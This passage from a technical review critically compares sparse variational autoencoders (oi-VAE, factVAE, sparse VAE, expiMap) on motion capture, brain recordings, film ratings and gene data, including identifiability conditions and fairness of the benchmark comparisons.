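The reported scores are probably reconstruction terms without the KL term, so they measure how well the model can copy an image from its code, without a penalty for the information in the code. They cannot be ordinary likelihoods, because a VAE with a linear decoder and a fixed noise level is a Gaussian model of the images, and the best possible Gaussian model of these images has an average log-likelihood of about 85. Reconstructing every image perfectly, apart from the noise, would score about 101 on the reconstruction term alone.

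### Which joints go together in walking

The walking data are recordings of one person from Carnegie Mellon University's motion capture database. Ainsworth and colleagues trained on up to ten trials of normal walking and tested on an eleventh, as well as on a harder twelfth trial of brisk walking. Each frame contains 59 angles from 29 joints, one to three per joint, and the angles from each joint form a group. The ten training trials contain 3,791 frames in total, and the model treats each frame as a separate example.

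After training on all ten trials, the models with 4, 8 and 16 latents had all effectively dropped the joints that hardly move in walking, namely the clavicles, fingers and toes. With more latents, each one became more local. In the smallest model, one latent covered parts of the left hand together with the head and neck, whereas the largest had separate latents for the two. (The account is not entirely consistent, since the left fingers appear both among the dropped joints and as part of a latent.)

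For the 16-latent model, Ainsworth and colleagues list the three joints with the largest group weights for each latent. Many of the lists make anatomical sense:

| Latent | Three joints with the largest group weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | left foot, left lower leg, left upper leg |
| 9 | right lower arm, right wrist, right upper arm |
| 2 and 10 | head, upper neck, lower neck |
| 6, 11 and 14 | thorax, upper back, lower back |
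| 5 | left lower leg, left upper leg, right lower leg |
| 7 | left hand, left thumb, upper back |
| 12 | left upper leg, right foot, root of the skeleton |

The first four rows are easy to name, unlike the last two. Latent 5 might reflect real coordination of the legs, or it might be the kind of mixture that Hirose and Yamamoto found, where a model with uncorrelated factors has to spread one factor over both sets of variables.

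Any matrix, sparse or dense, can yield a top-three list. Neighbouring joints also move together, so many methods would tend to put them in the same latent. The lists rank group weights from different joints, whose decoders may work on different scales. A plain VAE cannot produce such lists because it has no latent-to-group matrices, as Ainsworth and colleagues emphasise. A model with separate decoders and λ = 0 can, and would have been the natural comparison, but the walking experiment does not include one.

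The three latents in the repeated rows have their largest weights on the same parts of the trunk, which shows a limit of the method. If their nonzero weights are all on the same joints, the model may be able to replace the latents with mixtures of each other while increasing the penalty little or not at all. They could represent bending forwards, bending sideways and twisting, or three mixtures of those movements. A reader can label all three "trunk" from the weights, but would have to vary each latent and watch the figure move to see how they differ.

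### Fit on new walking data

Ainsworth and colleagues report these test log-likelihoods, where higher is better:

| Test recording | Model | 1 training trial | 2 trials | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walk | VAE, 16 latents | −3,518 | −251 | 18 | 114 |
| | oi-VAE, 4 latents | −2,722 | −214 | 27 | 70 |
| | oi-VAE, 8 latents | −3,196 | −195 | 29 | 75 |
| | oi-VAE, 16 latents | −3,550 | −188 | 31 | 108 |
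| Brisk walk | VAE, 16 latents | −723,795 | −15,413,445 | −19,302,644 | −19,303,072 |
| | oi-VAE, 4 latents | −664,608 | −13,438,602 | −19,289,548 | −19,302,680 |
| | oi-VAE, 8 latents | −283,352 | −10,305,693 | −19,356,218 | −19,302,764 |
| | oi-VAE, 16 latents | −198,663 | −6,781,047 | −19,299,964 | −19,302,924 |

They conclude that the penalty leads to "as good or better performance", with the clearest gains when training data are scarce. For normal walking, results for the two models with 16 latents are more mixed. The oi-VAE does better with two trials (−188 against −251) and five (31 against 18), but slightly worse with one trial and with ten (108 against 114).

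With one trial, the oi-VAE with four latents did best by a wide margin. This suggests a small code helps when there is very little data, but the table has no plain VAE with four or eight latents for comparison. It also has no oi-VAE with λ = 0, so the gains at two and five trials could come from the separate decoders or the prior on their weights. Every figure is for a single test recording, with no measure of variation between training runs.

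Both models fail on brisk walking, and do worse with more training data. With one trial, the plain VAE's log-likelihood is 3.6 times as far below zero as that of the 16-latent oi-VAE, and with two trials it is 2.3 times as far. Even the best of these scores means that the model assigns brisk walking almost no probability, though Ainsworth and colleagues call the improvements dramatic. With ten trials, all four models have log-likelihoods of about −19.3 million, and the best and worst differ by less than 400.

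Such close agreement between different models suggests a common cause, and the noise level is a likely one. The models learn one standard deviation σ for each angle and use it on every frame, so an error of size d lowers the log-likelihood by ½(d/σ)². If an angle hardly varies in the training walks, training makes its σ as small as possible. Ainsworth and colleagues added 0.001 to all standard deviations for numerical stability, so σ cannot fall below that value. When σ is 0.001, an error of a tenth of an angle's range lowers the log-likelihood of a single frame by 5,000.

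The length of training fits this explanation. Training ran for 1,000 epochs regardless of the amount of data, or about 6,000 steps with one trial and 60,000 with ten. At the learning rate used, the Adam optimiser changes log σ by roughly 0.001 per step at most. If σ starts near 1, 6,000 steps can reduce it to about 0.0025, while the longer runs have time to reach the limit. If this explanation is right, the oi-VAE did better with one and two trials because its noise estimates had shrunk less by the end of training, and the result is poor evidence that it predicts brisk walking better.

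Ainsworth and colleagues also drew 100 random codes from the prior for each model and decoded them into poses. The plain VAE produced some implausible poses and a few physically impossible ones, while the oi-VAE's poses all looked like walking. This was true even after training on ten trials, when the two models' likelihoods were close. They judged plausibility by eye and had no score for it.

The oi-VAE paper credits the better samples partly to disentangled latents. But samples cannot provide evidence of disentanglement, because a model with rotated latents would produce exactly the same distribution of poses. The samples may well show something else useful, which is that separate, regularised decoders make a better generator.

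### Networks in brain recordings

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. One person heard two streams of sound and had to pay attention to one. The recording has 106 trials with 385 time points each, and Ainsworth and colleagues treated the roughly 41,000 time points as independent examples. The groups were about 40 regions from a standard map of the brain. They averaged the activity within each region, which left 44 numbers per time point, or about one per region. Each group therefore had almost no internal structure, and the penalty mostly selected which individual signals each latent could influence.

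The model had 20 latents, each linked to a small set of regions. Ainsworth and colleagues matched two of the latents to known brain networks. Latent 6 covered early visual areas, auditory areas and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes, which they identified as the dorsal attention network for a task of this kind. Latent 15 covered the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, which belong to the default mode network, a set of regions most active when people are not engaged in a task.

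The appendix of the oi-VAE paper examines the three latents with the largest total group weights, latents 2, 5 and 11. It reports that these were harder to interpret than some of the others, although latent 11 resembled the ventral stream, a visual pathway. The paper describes this as unsurprising, since the strongest components in standard analyses of brain recordings usually come from eye movements or the heartbeat. It also suggests that the size of the group weights may not be the best guide to which latents are interpretable. Part of the problem may again be the difference in scale between decoders.

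This qualification matters because a scientist with a new dataset would probably start with the strongest latents, and the two named in the main text were not the strongest. Ainsworth and colleagues also give two values of λ for this experiment, 1 in the main text and 10 in the appendix, so it is unclear how strong a penalty produced these networks.

They named the latents after training and had not predicted which networks should appear. With 20 latents and many known networks, a few would probably match by chance. Judging the matches requires knowing how often latents from an unpenalised model, or random sets of regions, resemble known networks as closely. A second training run would have shown whether the same networks reappear, and data from a second subject would have shown whether they are specific to one person. They give no held-out likelihood for the brain data, so we also don't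 know whether the penalty made the fit worse.

Neither of the real datasets has a disentanglement score, because their true factors are unknown. There was no obvious substitute, and three years later Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, still found no firm consensus on how to measure interpretability. One latent per factor may also be unrealistic. Mathieu and colleagues expect real data to have far more true factors than a model has latents, in which case the model must combine several factors in some latents or leave some factors out. But synthetic data would have allowed a harder test than the bars, and the oi-VAE scored poorly in later tests of that kind.

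### Separate encoders in the factVAE

The oi-VAE has a decoder for each group but only one encoder, which needs all the groups as input. If a sensor fails and one group is missing, the model cannot encode the example. Ainsworth and colleagues gave each group its own encoder as well in the factVAE, their second model of 2018. Combining the encoders' outputs is then difficult, particularly when some groups are unrelated to some latents.

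They use a product of experts. Each available group g gives a normal distribution for the latents, and the model multiplies these distributions together with the prior:

q(z | x) ∝ p(z) ∏_g q_g(z | x(g))

The product is again a normal distribution. For a single latent, let μ_g be the mean from group g and τ_g its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The combined precision τ and mean μ are

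τ = 1 + Σ_g τ_g

μ = (Σ_g τ_g μ_g) / τ

The 1 is the precision of the prior. Suppose the left arm's encoder places a latent at 1.5 with precision 4, and the left leg's encoder places it at 0 with precision 1. The combined precision is 6 and the mean is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the arm data are missing, the precision falls to 2, the mean moves to 0 and the standard deviation rises to 0.71. The model can use whatever groups are available, and each additional group lowers the standard deviation.

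A group that is unrelated to a latent should have zero precision for it, so that the group does not affect the result. The factVAE makes this possible by penalizing matching encoder and decoder weights as one stack. The encoder weights determine the group's precision for the latent, so when the penalty removes the link between group and latent, the precision becomes zero. Averaging the encoders' outputs would not have the same effect, because zeros from unrelated groups would still pull the average towards zero.

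During training, they also hide some groups from the encoders at random but still score the model on all the available groups. The model therefore has to learn to predict the hidden groups from the others.

The main baseline is JMVAE+, a version of an earlier model, the joint multimodal VAE. It also has one encoder per group, but it combines them in an equal mixture, so each code comes from one group's encoder and cannot merge partial information from several groups. Another option would be a separate encoder for every combination of available groups, but seven groups would require 127 encoders.

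### The factVAE with groups removed

The first test again used noisy images of horizontal bars, but with each quadrant of the image as a group. Since each bar spans the full width of the image, a latent should link only the two upper quadrants or only the two lower ones. Ainsworth and colleagues found this pattern with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0. The model could also fill in the right half of an image from the left half.

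They describe this as recovering the true sparsity, which is accurate but weaker than recovering the true factors. All the bars in the upper half affect the same two quadrants, so a latent that mixes two of these bars would affect the same quadrants as a latent for a single bar. A model can therefore learn the correct pattern of links even if its latents are thoroughly mixed. This ambiguity could not arise in the oi-VAE's test because each bar had its own group.

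For motion capture, Ainsworth and colleagues divided the body into five groups: the core (back and head), two arms and two legs. Most latents interacted with only a few groups. Latents 1 and 4 were exceptions, and the researchers found that these two encode where the person is in the stride. This is encouraging because the stride affects the whole body, and the penalty did not prevent the model from learning broad latents for it. But the model used two latents for the stride, and neither could be clearly named from its links alone, so the interpretation came from examining what they encode.

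This experiment has the control that the oi-VAE's walking test lacked, a version of the same model with λ = 0. The scores are log-likelihoods for one held-out walking sequence:

| Model | 1 training trial | 2 trials | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMVAE+ | −620 | −166 | −77 | 54 |
| factVAE, λ = 0 | −600 | −117 | −21 | 89 |
| factVAE, λ = 1 | −555 | 9 | −13 | 83 |

With one or two trials, the penalty accounts for most of the factVAE's advantage over JMVAE+. It adds 45 with one trial and 126 with two, while the rest of the model adds 20 and 49. With five trials, the penalty adds only 8 and the rest of the model adds 56. With ten, the penalty subtracts 6. The plain VAE also scored 6 higher than the 16-latent oi-VAE at ten trials, so both experiments suggest that the penalty helps most with little data and hurts slightly once data are plentiful.

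The differences at five and ten trials may be noise, though. The penalised factVAE scored 9 with two trials but −13 with five, despite having more than twice the data. Chance differences between training runs, or between the trials used for training, must be large enough to produce that drop of 22, so they could easily account for a gain of 8 or a loss of 6.

Ainsworth and colleagues also reconstructed the full pose from the core alone, without the arms and legs. They judged the reconstructed poses to be very accurate, even though the head and back move only subtly in walking. This is consistent with the latents representing the stride, which the model can estimate from any part of the body that moves with it.

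The last test used photographs of 114 people from the CVL Face Database. Each person appears in up to seven poses, five with the head at different angles and two with a smile. Each pose is a group, and some people lack some poses. Ainsworth and colleagues trained the model on 100 people, then reconstructed each pose from the person's other poses. The reconstructions were clear for people in the training set. For the 14 new people, the model picked up the main features and could produce pictures of them smiling with their teeth showing. When the database had no such photograph of a person, the result was noisy but did show a toothy smile.

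The face results are only pictures, with no reconstruction score, no version with λ = 0 and no table of the links between latents and poses. The product of experts and the random hiding of groups could explain the results without sparsity. It is also less clear what sparse links would mean for this data. A person's identity affects all seven photographs, so the most important latents should be linked to every group.

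## The sparse VAE and its comparison with the oi-VAE

The oi-VAE needs outputs that come in groups, but many datasets have no such groups. In a table of film ratings or gene activity, for example, each column is a separate feature. Moran and colleagues built the sparse VAE for such tables. It penalises the link between each latent and each feature, as if every feature were a group of one. They also compared the sparse VAE with the oi-VAE in their experiments, and proved that sparse links can determine the true factors under certain conditions, a question that Ainsworth and colleagues did not study.

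### A mask for each feature

All features share one decoder network f. Each feature j also has a mask w_j, which contains one number per latent. To produce feature j, the model multiplies the latents by the mask, entry by entry, runs the decoder on the result and keeps only output j:

x_j = f_j(w_j ⊙ z) + noise

If two latents have values (1.5, −2) and a feature has the mask (1, 0), the decoder receives (1.5, 0) for that feature, so the second latent cannot affect it, whatever the later layers do. The features' masks form the rows of a matrix W, which has one column per latent. The nonzero entries in a latent's column are its support.

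The oi-VAE has a separate decoder for each group, whereas the sparse VAE uses all the features to train a single decoder. The sparse VAE takes more computing time than an ordinary VAE. Each feature has its own mask, which changes the decoder's input, so the decoder must run once per feature. With 300 films, a gradient step takes 300 decoder passes instead of one. In the largest test by Moran and colleagues, with 1,000 films and 100,000 users, the sparse VAE was about 100 times slower than a VAE.

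### The spike-and-slab lasso

A lasso penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with the same strength, λ. A λ large enough to remove the spurious links also shrinks the real ones, and reducing λ to avoid this shrinkage leaves spurious links in place. Moran and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing the group lasso with the spike-and-slab lasso, a prior that Ročková and George introduced in 2018.

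The prior on each weight mixes two Laplace distributions. Negligible weights come from the narrow "spike", with density ψ₀(w) = (λ₀/2) exp(−λ₀|w|), and real links come from the wide "slab", whose density ψ₁ has the same form with a much smaller λ₁. With λ₀ = 10 and λ₁ = 1, the average size of a weight is 0.1 in the spike and 1 in the slab. For each latent k, the model learns the share η_k of features that the latent influences.

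Given a weight w, the probability that it came from the slab is

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − η)/η) · ψ₀(w)/ψ₁(w))

and the force pulling it towards zero is a blend of the two penalties:

λ* = pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₀

For a latent with η = 0.3, the force is 9.6 on a weight near zero, 2.9 on a weight of 0.5 and 1.03 on a weight of 1. Small weights therefore get almost the full spike penalty, and large ones little more than the slab penalty.

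Adding up the force from zero to a weight's size gives the total penalty on that weight. For large weights, the penalty is about 3.2 for having the link at all, plus 1 per unit of size. A weight of 1 has a penalty of 4.2 and a weight of 3 has a penalty of 6.2, whereas a lasso would penalize the larger weight three times as much as the smaller one. The spike-and-slab lasso is thus closer to counting links than any penalty on lengths is. It still cannot pick out the true solution when a wrong one has fewer links, as in the example of leaning and twisting.

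Training repeats three steps:

1. For every pair of feature and latent, compute p from the current weight and the current η_k.
2. Update each latent's share: η_k = (Σ_j p_jk + a − 1)/(a + b + G − 2), where G is the number of features and a and b are settings of the prior on η_k.
3. Take a gradient step on the encoder, the decoder and the masks, with the penalty λ*|w_jk| on each mask weight.

Moran and colleagues set a = 1 and b = G in all their experiments, so η_k is the sum of the latent's link probabilities divided by 2G − 1. A latent linked to few features gets a small η_k, which raises the penalty for its links, and a superfluous latent tends to lose them all. A latent linked to many features gets a larger η_k, which lowers the penalty for adding links. With the penalty settings above, the penalty for a link falls from 5.3 at η = 0.05 to 2.4 at η = 0.5. The oi-VAE does not adjust its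 λ in this way for factors that affect nearly everything.

### Anchor features and the identifiability theorem

An anchor feature depends on only one factor. In news articles, "goalkeeper" might be an anchor for sport and "senator" an anchor for politics, while "boycott" could depend on both. The theorem of Moran and colleagues assumes that every factor has at least two anchors, which respond to it through the same, possibly nonlinear, function. The factors can be correlated, and nobody has to know which features are the anchors. A factor can also affect any number of other features, so a broad factor like walking speed is allowed if two features depend on it alone. Reaching and waving in the four-jointed figure have no anchors, because the shoulder and the elbow each respond to both.

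The proof starts with the case where the anchors are known. Each anchor is a noisy reading of a single factor. A second model that fits the data equally well must predict the same expected value for that anchor using only one latent. That latent must therefore be a relabelled version of the true factor, with no other factor mixed in.

It remains to find the anchors, and they leave a trace in the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose that sport and politics each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Two words depend only on sport, each with weight 1, two depend only on politics in the same way, and a fifth depends on both with weights of 0.5. The noise is independent between words, so it does not affect these covariances:

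| Pair of words | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Two sport anchors | 1 |
| Sport anchor and mixed word | 0.8 |
| Sport anchor and politics anchor | 0.6 |

Each anchor has its largest covariance with its partner, which is how unlimited data would reveal the pairs.

This requires two more conditions. The first limits how strongly the other features respond. If the mixed word had weights of 1 and 1, its covariance with a sport anchor would be 1.6, and it would look like the better partner. The second is that each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. Moran and colleagues illustrate a failure with a news collection in which every article about sport also discusses politics, and vice versa. A sport anchor then covaries with a politics anchor as much as with the other sport anchor, so nothing in the data separates the two topics. If the factors have equal variance, any correlation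 below 1 satisfies the condition, but if politics has twice the standard deviation of sport, a correlation of 0.5 violates it.

Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, prove a stronger version. The two anchors may now differ by a constant factor. If one responds twice as strongly as the other, its covariance with every other feature is also twice as large, so the two rows of the covariance matrix are parallel. The proof identifies anchors by parallel rows instead of large covariances, so a mixed word with weights of 1 and 1 is no longer a problem. The ratio between the rows determines how much of each anchor's variance is noise, and removing that noise recovers the joint distribution of the factors up to a relabelling of each one. Unlimited data also determine the number of factors and the support of W.

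In exchange, the anchors' response must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Anchors that depended only on the square of a factor, for example, could not reveal its sign. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) similarly relaxes the original assumption, requiring only that the expected values of the two anchors be linearly related.

### Why the theorem does not guarantee recovery

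The theorem concerns the model that generated the data and shows that solutions with the assumed anchor structure agree on the factors. A dense decoder can still produce the same data from mixed latents, so training has to find a sparse solution among many others that fit equally well. The sparse VAE uses the spike-and-slab lasso prior for this. The proof does not rely on that prior, and Moran and colleagues note that another sparsity-inducing prior could replace it.

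Moran and colleagues also give two conditions under which training would recover the true factors from unlimited data. The encoder must be able to represent the exact distribution of the latents given an example, and training must find the best possible value of the objective. The first condition is hard to meet because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent, but observing a feature that depends on two latents makes those latents dependent. If z₁ + z₂ is known to be 3, for example, a higher z₁ implies a lower z₂. The second is hard to meet because the objective has many local optima, so they offer no guarantee for the training algorithm.

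Moran and Krishnan found that the sparsity prior worked better than using the theorem more directly by picking out the anchors from the covariance matrix and fixing their masks. They suspect that neural networks train better with soft preferences than with hard restrictions.

It is also hard to check whether anchors exist in real data. Xu, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiable and interpretable nonparametric factor analysis*, observe that researchers typically don't know which features are anchors. They construct artificial anchors with a separate dimension-reduction method before fitting their model, which keeps the mapping from factors to features linear. In their view, attempts to make deep models identifiable, such as the sparse VAE, don't solve other problems, including poor performance on small samples.

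### A test with two known factors

The synthetic test has two factors and seven features, with these expected values:

z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂, 7z₁z₂

Moran and colleagues added noise with variance 0.5 and varied the correlation between the factors from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, with 25 datasets at each level. The models had five latents, three more than necessary.

In an example with 1,000 samples and a correlation of 0.6, the sparse VAE found both factors and emptied the three spare columns of W. An ordinary VAE recovered the second factor fairly well but not the first. The sparse VAE also had a higher DCI disentanglement score than the VAE at every correlation tested. Its score stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined, even though the theorem allows any correlation below 1 between factors of equal variance. Moran and colleagues also list settings for the oi-VAE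 on these data and report that the sparse VAE recovered the factors best.

This is much better evidence of disentanglement than the oi-VAE's bars, because one feature depends on both factors, three are nonlinear in a single factor or in the product of the two, and the factors can be strongly correlated. But the problem is still tiny, and four of the seven features are linear in a single factor.

The data do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, either. The features z₁ and 2z₁ respond at different strengths, which the original version rules out. The 2026 version allows this but requires that only anchors have parallel rows. Since the factors are normally distributed with mean zero, 3z₁² and 7z₁z₂ have zero covariance with all five other features, so their rows are indistinguishable even though 7z₁z₂ depends on both factors. The good scores are therefore evidence about the training method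 more than confirmation of the theorem. Another theory may explain them better. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that this dataset meets the conditions of two of its own identifiability theorems, which differ from those of the sparse VAE's theorem.

Moran and colleagues also tried a much weaker penalty, reducing λ₀ from 10 and λ₁ from 1 to 0.001. With equal values, the prior becomes an ordinary lasso, and values this small make it very weak. The model did only slightly worse on prediction and DCI, and its W was still somewhat sparse. Most of the advantage over the VAE therefore seems to come from giving each feature its own mask, not from penalizing the masks strongly.

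The published objective suggests two reasons why the penalty's strength matters so little. The fit term is summed over all samples while the penalty is counted once, so even the stronger setting is mild on a large dataset. The objective also has no prior on the decoder's weights, so the model can shrink the masks by rescaling, a loophole that Ainsworth and colleagues closed in the oi-VAE.

Moran and colleagues also tried the horseshoe, another popular sparsity prior. It matched the spike-and-slab lasso when the factors were weakly correlated, but had a lower DCI score and a larger prediction error when they were strongly correlated.

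### Films, abstracts and mouse cells

The comparison on larger datasets covers four tests:

- MovieLens contains film ratings. Moran and colleagues took 100,000 users and the 300 most-rated films, and recorded a 1 for each rating of four stars or more and a 0 otherwise.
- PeerRead contains the abstracts of about 11,000 computer science papers, as counts of the 500 most frequent words.
- The shifted PeerRead test uses artificial word counts generated from 20 topics that a topic model had found in PeerRead. In the training data, ten of the topics are noisy copies of the other ten. In the test data, all 20 vary as they did in the original abstracts.
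- The Zeisel data record the activity of 558 genes in 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex. Here a regression predicts each cell's type from the latents, which the models learned without seeing the types.

Besides the VAE and the oi-VAE, the baselines included variational sparse coding (VSC), which makes the code sparse instead of the mapping, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older linear method. The loss is the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, so lower is better. Recall@5 compares a model's top five suggestions for each user with films the user liked.

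| Test | Sparse VAE | VAE | oi-VAE | VSC | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, loss | 170.9 | 175.9 | 212.1 | 192.2 | 198.6 |
| MovieLens, Recall@5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| PeerRead, loss | 245.0 | 252.6 | 260.6 | 252.9 | 267.2 |
| Shifted PeerRead, large shift, loss | 52.4 | 54.6 | 65.7 | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| Shifted PeerRead, medium shift, loss | 49.2 | 52.3 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
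| Shifted PeerRead, small shift, loss | 48.6 | 50.8 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| Mouse cells, accuracy of cell type | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The sparse VAE performs best in every row, so sparse links need not reduce accuracy. Its lead over the VAE is modest. On MovieLens, the losses differ by 5.0, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 2.4 across five data splits. For the mouse cells, the gap of 0.01 is smaller than the VAE's standard deviation of 0.016.

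The oi-VAE does far worse, coming last in every row except PeerRead, where only NMF has a higher loss. On MovieLens it trails the VAE by 36, seven times the gap between the VAE and the sparse VAE. About half of its top suggestions there are wrong.

The sparse VAE predicts better than the VAE in all three versions of the test, but it is no more robust to the shift. The losses of both models rise by 3.8 between the small shift and the large one. This gives little support to the hypothesis of Moran and colleagues, who expected sparse links to help most when the correlations between factors change after training, because a model that ties each latent to a few words should depend less on which topics usually occur together. The shift also doesn't explain the oi-VAE's result, since its loss barely changes between the three versions.

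None of these four tests measures disentanglement. For interpretability, Moran and colleagues list the films with the largest mask weights for some of the latents. One latent has *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*, and another has *A Bug's Life*, *Monsters, Inc.* and two *Toy Story* films. These are easy to name, but NMF yields similar lists for science fiction and animated children's films, so readable lists are evidently not hard to get from film ratings. Without lists for the oi-VAE, we can't tell whether its latents were easier or harder to name.

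### Was it a fair test of the oi-VAE?

Moran and colleagues ran the oi-VAE with λ = 1 and p = 5 on every dataset, where p is the number of values each latent-to-group matrix outputs. For the sparse VAE, they set λ₀ and λ₁ to 10 and 1 for MovieLens and the mouse cells, 5 and 0.001 for PeerRead, and 5 and 0.01 for the shifted version. They tried five strengths for the β-VAE and reported the best. They made no such adjustments for the oi-VAE, VSC or NMF.

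With 100,000 users, a λ of 1 is a penalty 100,000 times stronger if the fit term averages over examples than if it sums them. If the penalty was far too strong on MovieLens, it would have removed most of the links between latents and films, and the model would have recommended nearly the same popular films to everyone. Comparing the model with a baseline that recommends the same popular films to everyone would have shown whether this happened. On the mouse cells, at least, the oi-VAE's latents carried information, since they predicted the cell type with 80 per cent accuracy.

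The data also put the oi-VAE at a disadvantage, because the films, words and genes came without natural groups. Moran and colleagues do not say how they divided the features. If each film was its own group, the oi-VAE had to train 300 decoders, each on a single column of ones and zeros, while the sparse VAE could train one decoder on all 300 columns. A group of one film also has no internal structure for its decoder to learn, which removes the main benefit of having groups.

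The two models differ in their priors, their decoders and how carefully their penalties were set, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the group lasso. The experiment with weak penalties comes closest to testing the prior alone. With an ordinary lasso, which is a group lasso on single weights, the sparse VAE lost very little on the synthetic data. This suggests that the prior is not the main reason for the gap. But a lasso of strength 0.001 hardly shrinks anything, so the experiment does not show how much the model would lose with a lasso strong enough to remove links by itself.

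A fairer comparison would tune λ on held-out data and include recordings with natural groups, such as the walking data, where the sparse VAE would have to treat the angles of one joint as unrelated features. On present evidence, the oi-VAE with an untuned penalty is a poor choice for tabular data without natural groups, and its accuracy on the data it was designed for is still unknown.

### Factors shared between studies

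The extension by Moran and Krishnan applies the same kind of mask to data from several studies at once. Each feature has one mask for factors common to all the studies and another for factors specific to each study, and all the studies share one decoder. Moran and Krishnan compare the extension with two other multi-study methods, but not with the oi-VAE.

In simulated counts of 5,000 genes, their model scored much higher on disentanglement than multiGroupVI, a deep model that separates shared from study-specific latents but has no sparse mapping. The two models did about equally well at the coarser task of sorting genes into shared and study-specific sets. The sparse mapping thus helped to separate individual factors but made little difference to the coarser task. This is a second result on synthetic data that favours sparse links, though here too the models differ in more than the penalty.

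A routine step in data preparation also reduced sparsity in the simulation. Scaling each sample so that its gene activity adds up to one makes all the genes depend slightly on each other, which made some columns of the shared matrix dense. Moran and Krishnan excluded columns with more than 25 per cent nonzero entries when they scored how well the model had recovered the pattern of links. A user with real data would have to decide whether a dense column reflects the scaling or a biological process that affects many genes.

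They then fitted the model to gene activity in blood platelets from 1,463 people who were healthy or had one of several diseases. For each latent, they kept the genes with an absolute mask weight above 0.5 and tested whether known biological processes were over-represented among them. They found over-representation for 96 per cent of the shared latents and 56 per cent of the disease-specific ones, many of which had very few genes. The result supports the claim that the latents are biologically meaningful, but it does not show that each captures a single process, because a latent that mixed two processes would also pass the test.

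## Gene programs in single-cell data

Moran and Krishnan trained their model first and then looked up which biological processes each latent's genes belong to. Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023) reversed this order in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*. Their model, expiMap, ties each latent to one gene program, a list of genes that biologists already believe work together. Every latent therefore has a name before training, and the group lasso only selects which latents to keep.

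The data are counts of RNA molecules for thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Biologists have pooled such counts into large atlases of healthy tissue. A researcher with a new dataset, called the query, wants to match its cells to those in the atlas and find out how the two sets differ. Differences between laboratories and instruments, known as batch effects, make this comparison harder, so expiMap also takes a label for each cell's study as input.

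### How expiMap uses the group lasso

expiMap is a VAE with a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder. The decoder's matrix W has one row per gene and one column per program, so a user who supplies 400 programs gets 400 latents. A mask holds W_ij at zero whenever gene i is not on the list of program j. This is the hard mask. Because published gene lists are incomplete, there is also a soft mask, which lets unlisted genes join a program at a price. The two penalties on W are then

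α Σ_j ‖W_j‖ + γ Σ_j Σ_(i not in program j) |W_ij|

where W_j is the whole column of program j. Lotfollahi and colleagues take the prior behind the left-hand term from the oi-VAE, but they use a different block. All the genes together form one group, so this is the whole-latent penalty, and it removes programs rather than links. The mask keeps each latent's support small. The terms of the loss divide up as follows:

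| Term | Block | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group lasso (α) | All the gene weights of one latent | Switches off whole programs |
| Soft mask (γ) | One latent and one unlisted gene | Lets a few extra genes join a program |
| Lasso on new latents | One latent and one gene | Keeps programs learned from the query short |
| Independence penalty | None, acts on the code | Discourages new latents from repeating others |
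| KL term | None, acts on the code | Keeps the code close to the prior |

Training applies the two penalties on W in turn. Suppose a program has two listed genes with weights 0.3 and 0.4, and two unlisted genes have reached 0.05 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.1 for both penalties, the soft mask first cuts the unlisted weights to 0 and 0.05. The group lasso then reduces the norm of the whole column by 0.1, which leaves weights of 0.24, 0.32, 0 and 0.04, so one unlisted gene has joined the program with a small weight.

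How far a program can depart from its gene list depends on γ. Lotfollahi and colleagues advise users to raise the penalty if fewer than 90 per cent of the unlisted weights end at zero. This limit is loose, because with 2,000 genes and a program of 50 it would allow 195 unlisted genes, almost four times as many as the list contains. *Supervised discovery of interpretable gene programs from single-cell data*, which introduces a rival method called Spectra, used a stricter limit of 95 per cent when comparing the two. It also notes that expiMap's default settings cannot add genes to a program, and that most of the demonstrations in the expiMap paper use those defaults.

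### A name does not fix a score

Even a hard mask leaves some freedom in what a latent measures. Reactome, the pathway database that supplies most of expiMap's programs, is a hierarchy, so many of its gene lists lie inside longer ones. Let program A be contained in program B, with columns a and b and scores z_A and z_B. For any number c,

z_A a + z_B b = (z_A − c z_B) a + z_B (b + c a)

The new column b + c a still contains only genes from B, so both versions obey the mask, and they predict the same counts for every cell. But the score labelled A is now a mixture of the original A and B scores. The KL term tends to favour uncorrelated scores, which helps if the true activities of A and B are independent. But related pathways often rise and fall together, and then the KL term favours a mixture.

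The group lasso adds a preference for programs with general names. As in the walking-speed example, the whole-latent penalty is lower for one shared latent than for two that always rise together, so a parent program tends to replace smaller ones whose genes it contains. The penalty also favors programs with more genes. A program whose weights are all zero can become active again only if the norm of the gradient for its whole column exceeds α, and a column with more genes has a larger norm. If every gene contributes equally, a 12-gene program needs a gradient per gene 6.4 times as large as the 491-gene program "immune system" does. Yuan and Lin's weighting by block size would remove this advantage, but expiMap's penalty doesn't include that weighting.

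The expiMap model found specific gene programs. For B cells, it identified B-cell receptor signalling and antigen presentation, while a standard gene-set test returned broad terms such as "immune response".

The sign of a score is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both a latent and its column of weights leaves the output unchanged. So a high score can mean that the program is less active. Lotfollahi and colleagues correct for this after training by checking whether most of a program's weights are positive or negative.

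### Mapping cells treated with interferon

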